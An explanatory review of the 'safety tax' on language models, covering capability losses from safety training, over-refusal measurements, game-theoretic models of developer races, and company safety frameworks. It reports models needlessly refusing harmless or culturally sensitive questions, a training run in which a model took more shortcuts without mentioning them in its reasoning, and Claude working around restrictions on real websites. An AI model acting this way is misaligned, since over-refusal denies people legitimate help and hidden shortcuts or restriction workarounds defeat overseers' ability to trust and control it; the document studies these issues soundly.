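Researchers measured the alignment tax long before reasoning models existed. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues with the first study, in 2021. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes later work by Lin and colleagues, who found that RLHF lowered scores in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Of the remedies they tested, merging the models from before and after RLHF worked best.

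The loss can be much larger in reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied three such models with 32 billion parameters, all built from the ordinary model Qwen-32B-instruct. They trained each for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers, using one of two data sets. In DirectRefusal, every example contains the same short piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the examples contain long reasoning that another model wrote.

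The table shows the results for one of the three, s1.1-32B. Accuracy is the average over AIME24 and MATH500, which test mathematics, and GPQA, which tests graduate-level science. The last column is the share of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

| Model | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.4% | 60.4% |
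| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model almost completely safe on these questions but lowered its accuracy below its level before reasoning training. The training took only ten minutes on eight GPUs, so the drawback was almost entirely the lost accuracy. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points, and the model still gave harmful answers almost twice as often as Qwen-32B-instruct.

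Results for the other two models suggest that much of the lost accuracy brought no gain in safety. After training on SafeChain, LIMO32B lost 8 points on GPQA, and its share of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. DeepSeek32B lost only 1 point, and its share of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek32B lost so little because a related DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain reasoning, so the examples resembled DeepSeek32B's own output.

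Longer reasoning probably does not explain why accuracy was preserved. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* cites a study in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and accuracy. DirectRefusal's examples also have short reasoning, but it is identical in every example, which may teach a model to stop reasoning. Training the same models on 1,000 harmless questions with equally short, identical reasoning would show how much the format alone reduces accuracy.

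### Attempts to remove the loss

If safety training damages other abilities by changing parameters they depend on, a designer can try to block those changes. A gradient is the direction of parameter change that improves an objective fastest. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compute gradients on small sets of general questions as well as on the safety examples. They then remove any part of each safety update that lies along the general gradients. For example, if a model has two parameters and general ability depends only on the first, a safety update of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4).

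The experiments used two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and a second stage of training on preferences. StrongReject and WildChat are safety tests, IFEval measures how well a model follows precise instructions, and MMLU tests general knowledge. Higher scores are better on all four.

| Model | StrongReject | WildChat | IFEval | MMLU |
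|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before safety training | 56.6 | 15.8 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| Llama, standard training | 99.9 | 59.4 | 43.3 | 69.0 |
| Llama, with projection | 94.5 | 45.8 | 57.7 | 70.0 |
| Qwen, before safety training | 44.8 | 16.0 | 64.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen, standard training | 95.5 | 65.8 | 51.9 | 72.1 |
| Qwen, with projection | 97.1 | 63.6 | 64.0 | 70.6 |

For Qwen, projection removed nearly all of the loss in instruction following with little change in safety, although the loss in general knowledge rose from 1.4 to 2.9 points. For Llama, projection reduced the loss in instruction following from 24 points to 10, but it also lowered the WildChat score by 14 points.

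The headline result is that projection raised the average gain over the original model from 34% to 43% for Qwen and from 20% to 33% for Llama. This figure averages the percentage changes on ten safety and capability tests, so a tiny change in a very low score can dominate it. On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, projection raised Qwen's score from 0.5% to 3.0%, which accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points added to Qwen's average gain. For Llama, SimpleQA accounts for more than the whole rise, because the other nine tests together lowered the average. Sun, Zhang and colleagues advise reading the average alongside the individual scores.

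Projection also replaces part of the performance loss with longer training. Supervised fine-tuning took 1 hour 49 minutes without it and 2 hours 56 minutes with it. The method protects only the abilities that its reference questions measure. When those questions covered helpfulness but not truthfulness, Qwen lost much of its factual recall.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) change the model before post-training begins. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and made about 1% of the text documents in which AI systems turn down a tempting but harmful option. Each test question describes a situation and offers two actions, such as building a successor that is loyal to the developers' goals or one that is loyal to the model's own. The documents reduced the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. On questions with no matching documents, the share fell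 from 40% to 6%. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, it was 9% with the documents and 34% without them.

The average score on seven capability tests fell from 49% to 45%, or to 47% when Tice and colleagues added the documents only late in training. They call this a minimal safety tax. But on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the score fell from 66% to 55%. PIQA questions have two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%, and the model lost about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. Each variant took some 20,000 GPU-hours to train, so the researchers trained each only once and cannot tell how much of a 2-to-4-point difference is due to chance. Their models are also too weak for tests in which an AI system acts over many steps, so the study shows a fall in misalignment only for simple choices.

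The most direct claim to have eliminated the tax comes from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*. Their method trains a reasoning model on safety, mathematics and programming together. It uses a projection like the one above, but removes part of a safety update only if that part would make reasoning worse. They prove that the total loss of reasoning performance is at most

(L/2) × (η₁²u₁² + η₂²u₂² + …),

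where η is the step size, u is the length of the combined safety and reasoning update, and L measures how quickly the reasoning gradient changes as the parameters move. Taking twice as many steps of half the size would halve this bound, if the updates stay equally long. The guarantee covers only the reasoning objective used in training.

After SAVeR², the average safety score of a model with 7 billion parameters rose from 44 to 93, while its average on five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8. Five other safety methods reduced performance on the same tests by 2.0 to 5.6 points. With SAVeR², the test average rose slightly for models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. Some of these differences are tiny. The smallest model's gain of 3.3 points on AIME24 is one extra correct answer, because the test has 30 problems. The 7-billion model's small average loss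 also includes a larger drop on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 39.8 to 33.7.

With a good training method, a model can become much safer on these tests and keep almost all of its average score. Together with LIMO32B's result, this makes it likely that most of the 31-point loss under DirectRefusal came from forgetting that a better method could have prevented. Safety training may still reduce performance in ways these tests don't measure, because they contain few questions that a cautious model might refuse.

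### Needless refusals and thinner answers

Sun, Liu and colleagues measured how often models refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. They used three sets of these questions, and the table gives the averages for models with 7 billion parameters.

| Safety training | Needless refusals | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 51.7 |
| SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3 |
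| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 64.7% | 97.1 |
| SAVeR², without harmless look-alikes | 47.7% | 99.0 |
| SAVeR², with harmless look-alikes | 22.3% | 96.1 |

The version of SAVeR² in the last row was also trained on harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. This more than halved its needless refusals, but it still refused almost five times as often as the original model. The safety scores in the paper's main comparison match those of the version without this training, so the model that kept nearly all of its reasoning ability appears to be the one that refused almost half of the harmless questions. These questions are deliberately confusing, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals.

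Some of this loss may be permanent, because no amount of training can help a model tell a locksmith from a burglar when both type the same words. But that cannot explain refusals of questions that are plainly harmless on a careful reading. Training on harmless questions that resemble harmful ones removed many of those refusals, but lowered the safety score by about 3 points.

Counting refusals misses answers that are merely less useful. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four large models with versions whose safety training they had largely undone. They asked both versions of each model harmless but sensitive-sounding questions in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, and another model judged which answer was more helpful. They define the safety cost as the share of comparisons that the modified version wins. When neither called a tie,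 the judge and native speakers picked the same answer 88% to 93% of the time.

The safety cost was higher in most non-English languages than in English, and many of them also gained less safety. Even in Chinese, where safety improved by nearly the same amount as in English, the cost was higher for most models. On the hardest set of questions, refusals explained most of the loss. On the other two sets, the models with safety training refused barely more often, but their answers were less useful, mainly because they gave fewer practical details and were less thorough.

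One of the models, Qwen3, had an average safety cost of 48% in other languages, compared with 57% in English, because its safety training had less effect in those languages. Users of those languages were therefore also less protected. Yoon and colleagues reproduced the pattern by training two smaller Qwen3 models that differed only in whether 20,000 of their examples were English safety data. The safety cost was 58% in English and averaged 42% in the other languages they could test.

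Safety training can also make a model withhold knowledge it still has. *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur et al., 2026) tested 26 models on 864 survey questions about values in 16 Middle Eastern and North African countries. The instruction-tuned models, which had completed post-training, refused 23.9% of the questions on sensitive subjects such as domestic violence and religious tolerance, and 12.4% of plainly harmless questions.

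Among 17 models of known size, size correlated only weakly (0.17) with the gap between the two rates, though with so few models a moderate relationship is still possible. The training method mattered more. One model with 32 billion parameters refused 9% of the sensitive questions after supervised fine-tuning, 19% after training on preferences and 36% after reinforcement learning. The answers it did give became no less accurate, so the training had not removed its knowledge of the material.

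GPT-5 had almost no gap and gave the most accurate answers on the sensitive questions, so a capable model does not need to refuse them so often. But the sensitive set has only 29 questions, and the results may not hold for other regions or subjects. Where the loss comes from refusals rather than forgetting, protecting general abilities during training will not recover it, and the developer has to change which questions the model learns to refuse.

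### Comparing costs at equal safety

A low safety tax means little if the training barely improved safety, as with Qwen3 outside English. The same problem affects the choice between methods. DirectRefusal lowered s1.1-32B's accuracy by 31 points and left 0.8% of answers harmful, while SafeChain lowered it by 7 points and left 30.8% harmful. These figures don't show which method loses less accuracy for the same level of safety. A fair comparison would adjust both until they leave the same share of harmful answers, for example by stopping DirectRefusal training earlier, and then compare accuracy.

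Two models may get similar scores on a safety test even when one is much safer. Suppose one model gives a harmful answer on 1% of attempts and another on 0.1%. A test with 300 prompts would find about three failures in the first model and most likely none in the second, so their scores would differ by only about one percentage point. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer from the first model and a 10% chance with the second. If the second model also scored slightly lower on mathematics, a developer might reject it because the safety test showed too little benefit to justify the lower score.

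Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies and concluded that safety scores can improve while the safety they are meant to measure remains uncertain. The measured success of attacks depends on how many attempts the attacker gets, who judges the answers and what defences are in place. They recommend fixing the number of attempts before testing. For a fair comparison, the attacks should also differ from those used in training, because a model can learn to recognise one kind of attack without becoming safer against others.

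Training on a safety measure can also make the measure less reliable. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have concluded that the penalty had made the model much safer, and any fall in capability would have seemed justified. Google gave the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

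## Models of competition between developers who pay for safety

If safety training makes a model refuse useful requests or score lower in mathematics, its developer may lose customers to a less careful rival. A small game with invented numbers illustrates when the risk of losing customers gives a developer reason to drop a safety constraint.

Two developers compete for a prize worth 1. Each wins with probability 1/2 plus k times its lead in performance. Keeping the constraint lowers a developer's performance by δ, and dropping it costs the developer r in expected accident losses. With k = 5, r = 0.1 and δ = 5%, a developer's payoffs are:

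| | Rival keeps the constraint | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps it | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Developer drops it | 0.65 | 0.40 |

Dropping the constraint adds kδ − r = 0.15 to a developer's payoff whatever its rival does. Both therefore drop it and get 0.40 each, rather than the 0.50 each would get if both kept it. Their performance is equal again, but each now bears losses from accidents. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium because neither developer can gain by changing only its own choice.

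A developer gains by dropping the constraint when kδ exceeds r, which here means when δ exceeds 2%. At δ = 1%, dropping it would add only 0.05 to the probability of winning, which is less than the loss of 0.1, so both developers keep it. Both would still drop the constraint if δ fell from 5% to 2.5%, but they would keep it if δ fell further to 1.9%.

### What a lower bound on the cost implies

If δ is 5% because the training method is poor, a better method might bring it below 2%. A poor method probably caused much of the accuracy loss under DirectRefusal, for example. But if δ has a proven lower bound above 2%, no algorithm can bring it below 2%.

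In the example of Zonlex's special offer, the lower bound on regret over a million rounds was about 22,000 with a safety margin of 0.01, or 2.2% of what the best safe choice earns. If δ is that share of reward, both developers drop the limit, however good their algorithms are. With a margin of 0.1, the lower bound is only 0.24%, so a good enough algorithm might make the limit worth keeping.

A developer with the smaller margin has to change the learning problem. It can look for a safe action with a larger margin, or for a baseline that already earns nearly as much as the best safe policy. Prior knowledge helps if it rules out one of the look-alike environments on which the lower bound depends. More time also helps, since the 2.2% would fall to about 1.1% over four million rounds, but a rival might have won by then, and any lasting loss would remain.

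The remaining options are to change k or r. At δ = 5%, both developers keep the constraint if r rises above 0.25, for example because courts make them pay for more of the harm. They also keep it if k falls below 2, for example because buyers care less about small differences in performance.

The game assumes that each developer bears all its own accident losses. *To regulate or not* (2019) makes a similar assumption in a race where careful developers pay an extra cost and move more slowly. If half the losses fell on the rival instead, each developer would count only 0.05 of the 0.1, and the threshold would fall from 2% to 1%. At δ = 1.5%, both developers would then drop a constraint they would otherwise keep.

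### Racing to be first

Most published models assume that a disaster would harm everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

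A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. When μ is large, skill matters more than skimping on safety.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount x, its probability of winning rises by x/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth e × s. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the lower safety level makes a disaster more likely. The expected loss is x/n. Gain and loss balance at

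s = μ/(en),

or at s = 1 if this formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the probability of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

The table gives the probability of disaster for μ = 2, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
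|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about capabilities increases the danger in this model. A team that knows it is weak takes fewer safety precautions to compensate. When every team knows all the capabilities, the strongest team also takes fewer precautions if the runner-up is close. Its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between teams, e, so at full enmity (e = 1) a lead of 0.3 means a 70% risk of disaster.

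Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can also lower it. When μ = 5, e = 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

### Spending a safety improvement on performance

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive model of what happens when safety gets cheaper. After a breakthrough, a company can offer the same performance at less risk, or it can build a more capable and riskier system to beat its rivals. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, explains that this second response can cancel the whole benefit of the breakthrough.

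Economists call such offsetting behaviour risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) cites a review by Hedlund (2000), which found the effect in some settings and not in others. The effect depended on whether people noticed the safety measure, how much they thought it helped, whether they had a motive to change their behaviour, and how much control they had. A developer in a race can probably meet all four conditions.

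The two-developer game can produce an even worse result, in which making unconstrained systems safer increases accident losses. Suppose δ is 1% and a new technique makes unconstrained systems less accident-prone, lowering r from 0.1 to 0.04. The threshold falls from 2% to 0.8%, which is below δ, so both developers now drop the constraint. Each has expected accident losses of 0.04, up from zero before the improvement.

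In Trager and colleagues' model, companies cannot offset a safety improvement if they already operate at the performance boundary, where further performance is prohibitively expensive. Small improvements are therefore most useful when companies care little about safety. More cautious companies operate well below the boundary and may need a large improvement before total risk falls. Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely that an improvement would raise total risk in practice, because this happens in the model only under restrictive assumptions.

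In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft about rivalry between states, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find such an increase under a wider range of conditions. In their model, two states gradually learn about a technology and can move through three levels of knowledge. At the highest level, the technology is safe and sure to work. At the two lower levels, a state can wait or deploy the most capable version it can build. At the middle level, it can also deploy a less capable version that it understands better. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, which is less than 1.

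In one example, e is 0.3 and one state starts a level ahead of the other. If deploying the most capable version carries a 21% risk of disaster, both states wait, and they deploy the safer version only if the laggard catches up. The model's probabilities then imply a risk of disaster of about 4% for the whole race. If safety research lowers the 21% to 16%, both states deploy their most capable versions at once, and the risk for the whole race rises to about 17%. Even if research lowered the risk from deploying the most capable version to 5%, the risk for the whole race would be slightly above 5%.

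In this model, enmity itself never reduces the risk, but safety research is less likely to backfire when enmity is high, because the states may already be deploying their riskiest versions.

Stafford and colleagues also examine whether a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader. If enmity is high and even less advanced technology has a good chance of success, the laggard gambles on a version it barely understands. A close race is safer in this case because catching up would let the laggard achieve the same performance more safely. If enmity is only moderate, the laggard waits, and the danger rises once it catches up.

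### Cheaper compute and more competitors

A government may be able to influence how much computing power developers can buy. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who divide their compute between performance and safety. With amounts X and Y of compute, performance is p = B·X^β and safety is

s = A·Y^α·p^(−θ),

where s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster. A and B measure how productive the developer is, while α and β set how quickly safety and performance grow with compute. The safety tax enters through θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Each developer's probability of winning is its share of total performance.

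If a developer doubles both amounts of compute, s changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and the risk of disaster starts at 10%, this doubling raises the risk to about 13.6% when θ = 2, because safety does not keep up with performance, and lowers it to about 8.5% when θ = 0.5. Jensen and colleagues find that, for identical developers, a higher compute price improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β.

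A large enough subsidy to one developer leaves its rivals hardly able to compete, so the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy may increase the danger. Even helping the developer that fears a disaster more can increase the danger if its rival cuts corners on safety to keep up. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by solving the game for many combinations of parameters, but did not prove them.

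*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the researchers work, this is because a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part. For example, AGI might have a 40% chance of bringing the winner 10 and a 60% chance of causing a disaster in which every firm loses 8. A firm with no rivals would not build it, because the expected value is −0.8. If rivals are going to build it anyway, a firm that stays out still has an expected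 loss of 4.8, and joining the race gives it a chance to win the 10.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical market size, it can also make a catastrophe less likely, because firms spend more on safety too. Above that size, the effect on risk reverses. A limit on compute could therefore reduce safety in a market with few firms. In Jensen and colleagues' model, the effect of cheaper compute depends instead on how quickly safety gets harder to achieve as performance rises.

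### When a weak rule lowers safety

In the two-developer game with δ = 5%, an expected penalty above 0.15 for dropping the constraint would make both developers keep it, and each would gain 0.1. With an expected penalty of 0.1, both would still drop the constraint and would also incur the penalty.

A weak rule can also reduce safety, according to *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025). In the paper's model, a general developer first builds an AI system. A specialist, such as a company that serves hospitals, improves it and sells it, and the two share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist or both.

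In this example, we leave performance aside and assume that revenue equals the final safety level, that the companies split the revenue equally, and that each pays the square of the safety it adds. The table shows three cases.

| Minimum safety level | Final safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the specialist | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
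| 0.5 for the general developer, 1 for the specialist | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, each company adds 0.25. If a rule requires only the specialist to reach 0.4, the general developer can choose to add nothing, because the specialist has to make up the difference. The product then meets the legal minimum but is less safe than it would have been without the rule.

Stronger rules for both companies prevent this free-riding and raise both companies' profits, because each can invest in safety knowing that the other must do so too. Laufer and colleagues prove that the backfiring effect exists for a broad class of games with quadratic costs. It occurs only if the required minimum safety level is no higher than the level the companies would have reached without regulation, and it never occurs if the rule applies only to the general developer.

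*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) studies a similar supply chain and finds no such effect. The paper attributes the difference to the quadratic costs in Laufer and colleagues' model, and to the absence of bargaining and of competition between the companies that sell the final product. Whether a real rule would backfire may therefore depend on market details that a regulator would have to investigate.

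### Where the models disagree, and why

The models differ on whether the threat of a sufficiently severe disaster would deter developers from racing. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it would not, because the catastrophe term is the same in every player's payoff and cancels when a player compares waiting with deploying. In the two-developer game, a developer would then lose as much from accidents whether it kept or dropped the constraint, so the threshold for δ would be zero.

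In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach the opposite conclusion because a firm in their model can reduce the danger by slowing down. Two firms choose their speed of development while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If either firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both face a risk of disaster. The firms always race when the risk is low, and may either race or keep pace with safety when it is intermediate. When the risk is high, racing is not an equilibrium.

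Suppose full-speed development by both firms raises their profits by 10% a year, and safety advances at half that speed. If racing adds a disaster risk of more than 5% a year, racing forever is worth less to the two firms combined than keeping pace with safety. A higher risk may be needed to stop both firms from racing, because each could profit at the other's expense by moving ahead alone.

Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about information. Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once, so they can use information about rivals only to decide how far to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other during the race. If a firm can hide its progress until deployment, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Jensen and colleagues describe a 2022 model in which revealing capabilities reduces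 risk, except in highly rivalrous races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

The models also disagree about how competitors respond when one developer promises to be careful. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a credible promise leads competitors to slow down too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that the response depends on the size of the prize. If one of N equally fast labs slows slightly, the others slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what a lab has even without winning, and speed up if it is worth less. This multiple is 0 for two labs, so the other lab always slows down, but it rises to 3 for three labs and 8 for four.

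The models differ on how much of a safety improvement competition cancels. In Gan's example, three labs racing at full speed have a 75% risk of catastrophe. Making safety research 25% more productive would cut this to 63% if they kept the same speed, but they race faster, and the risk falls only to 66%. For the larger improvements Gan tried, racing faster cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain. In Stafford and colleagues' model, states can lose more than the whole gain because they choose among a few separate versions, so a small improvement can trigger a jump to a much riskier one, whereas Gan's labs adjust their research spending gradually.

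### How little of this has evidence behind it

Experiments on safety training give estimates of δ, but the race models mostly assume values for the parameters that correspond to k and r. Gan takes the 75% risk from a scenario and calls the numbers illustrative. Jensen and colleagues base their performance formula on measurements of how neural networks improve with compute, but note that there is far less research on how safety scales.

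Evidence from companies is also limited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that developers that delay a release for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors. It also notes little evidence on how well voluntary safety measures work in the long term.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested some of these ideas on 338 people recruited online. Participants played companies in a two-player race. In each round, they chose safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100. But each unsafe choice raised the winner's risk of losing everything, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

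The data supported neither of the preregistered hypotheses. Participants chose unsafe development about as often at a maximum risk of 90% as at 60%, and a separate measure of their attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

Exploratory analyses suggested that people responded to their rivals instead. When the race was level and a participant had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. Participants who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, as Stafford and colleagues' model predicts for some laggards, but this pattern was weaker. After both players had chosen safe development, the effect of race position was statistically significant in one full version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113).

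Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these associations do not establish cause. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would behave without competition. The risk fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment also did not test how developers respond to a disaster that would harm them all.

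## What AI developers have done when safety measures cost them

Fernández Domingos and Han could record every choice their players made and how much the players lost by it. Real developers publish only some of their decisions, and they usually give a reason but seldom say how much they gave up.

Many of these decisions appear in safety frameworks, in which a company sets out which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and how it will guard against them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the AI evaluation organisation METR counted twelve companies that had published a framework, although twenty had agreed to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul or afterwards. When a model is ready before its safeguards are, the company has to wait or break its promise.

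### Promises that depend on competitors

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its framework. OpenAI, in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, explains that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It sets itself four conditions:

- It must confirm that the risks have really changed.
- It must acknowledge the adjustment publicly.
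- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The reasoning is that a second dangerous system adds little danger if attackers can already use the first. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. One problem is that the least careful developer determines how far the others may weaken their safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of attacks and a rival's stopped 50%, the last condition would allow OpenAI to drop to 51%, and only OpenAI's own judgement of the overall risk would prevent that.

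A conditional promise can also discourage a rival from dropping its safety constraint. In the two-developer game with δ = 5%, a developer that drops the constraint is 0.15 better off than if both kept it, but 0.10 worse off once its rival drops it too. If payoffs build up evenly over the race, a developer gains by dropping the constraint only if its rival takes more than 40% of the race to do the same. But the rival has to notice first, which is hard when the safeguards are inside a company.

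Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped that commitment. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (also quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

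Competition was one reason for the change. Another was that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which was written by the person who led the rewrite.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic loosened its promise in anticipation of this situation, which it says has not yet arisen.

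The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic recommends that every developer of a model that could automate AI research make a strong case that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal the model to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic itself promises ambitious research projects on security against such attackers, detailed logs of its AI development and regular tests of its models' behaviour.

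Anthropic also makes three promises that depend on competitors. In the first two, a model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or if it comes with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
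| All competitors with highly capable models can make such an argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table leaves out the case in which a close competitor has a highly capable model and weak safeguards. A pause would hurt Anthropic most in that case, and Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" one, as it does in every case outside the table. Anthropic highlighted this assurance in version 3.1, in April. None of the revisions since February restored the unconditional promise to pause.

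If Anthropic goes ahead mainly because competitors already pose similar risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision. Otherwise, the chief executive and one other officer can approve it. The company must also publish how its safeguards compare with those of its competitors and how the comparison affected its decision. These rules make justifying a decision by pointing to competitors slower and more visible, but the company still makes the final decision.

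Google DeepMind has also linked its safeguards to those of other developers. When it announced version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind (2025) argued that the necessary security would take time to build, so all frontier developers should work towards it together. It published version 3.1 in April 2026. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, supports the stricter security level for misuse risks but finds that the framework still relies on the company's judgement, with little external accountability.

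### Costs that companies accepted

Some safety measures have little effect on a developer's ability to compete. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cited the incidents as its reason for suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations. Tests that need real websites now have to stop or use copies, so the company may learn less about how its models behave online. Its customers still get the same product, so any competitive disadvantage is indirect.

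Microsoft's draft code of conduct requires its models to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026). If, for example, an agent could finish 2% of a customer's tasks only by breaking a rule, an obedient agent would fail those tasks, while a rival's agent might complete them. Microsoft justifies the rule by the need for human control, which the draft ranks above capability and finishing a task. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so the rule had not reduced its models' performance. It plans to use a revised version from 2027.

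OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a security breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, forced the company to pause training its models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that in September OpenAI put off its stock market listing beyond 2026 while it continued its safety efforts. That may delay its access to new capital, but OpenAI may have had other reasons for postponing the listing.

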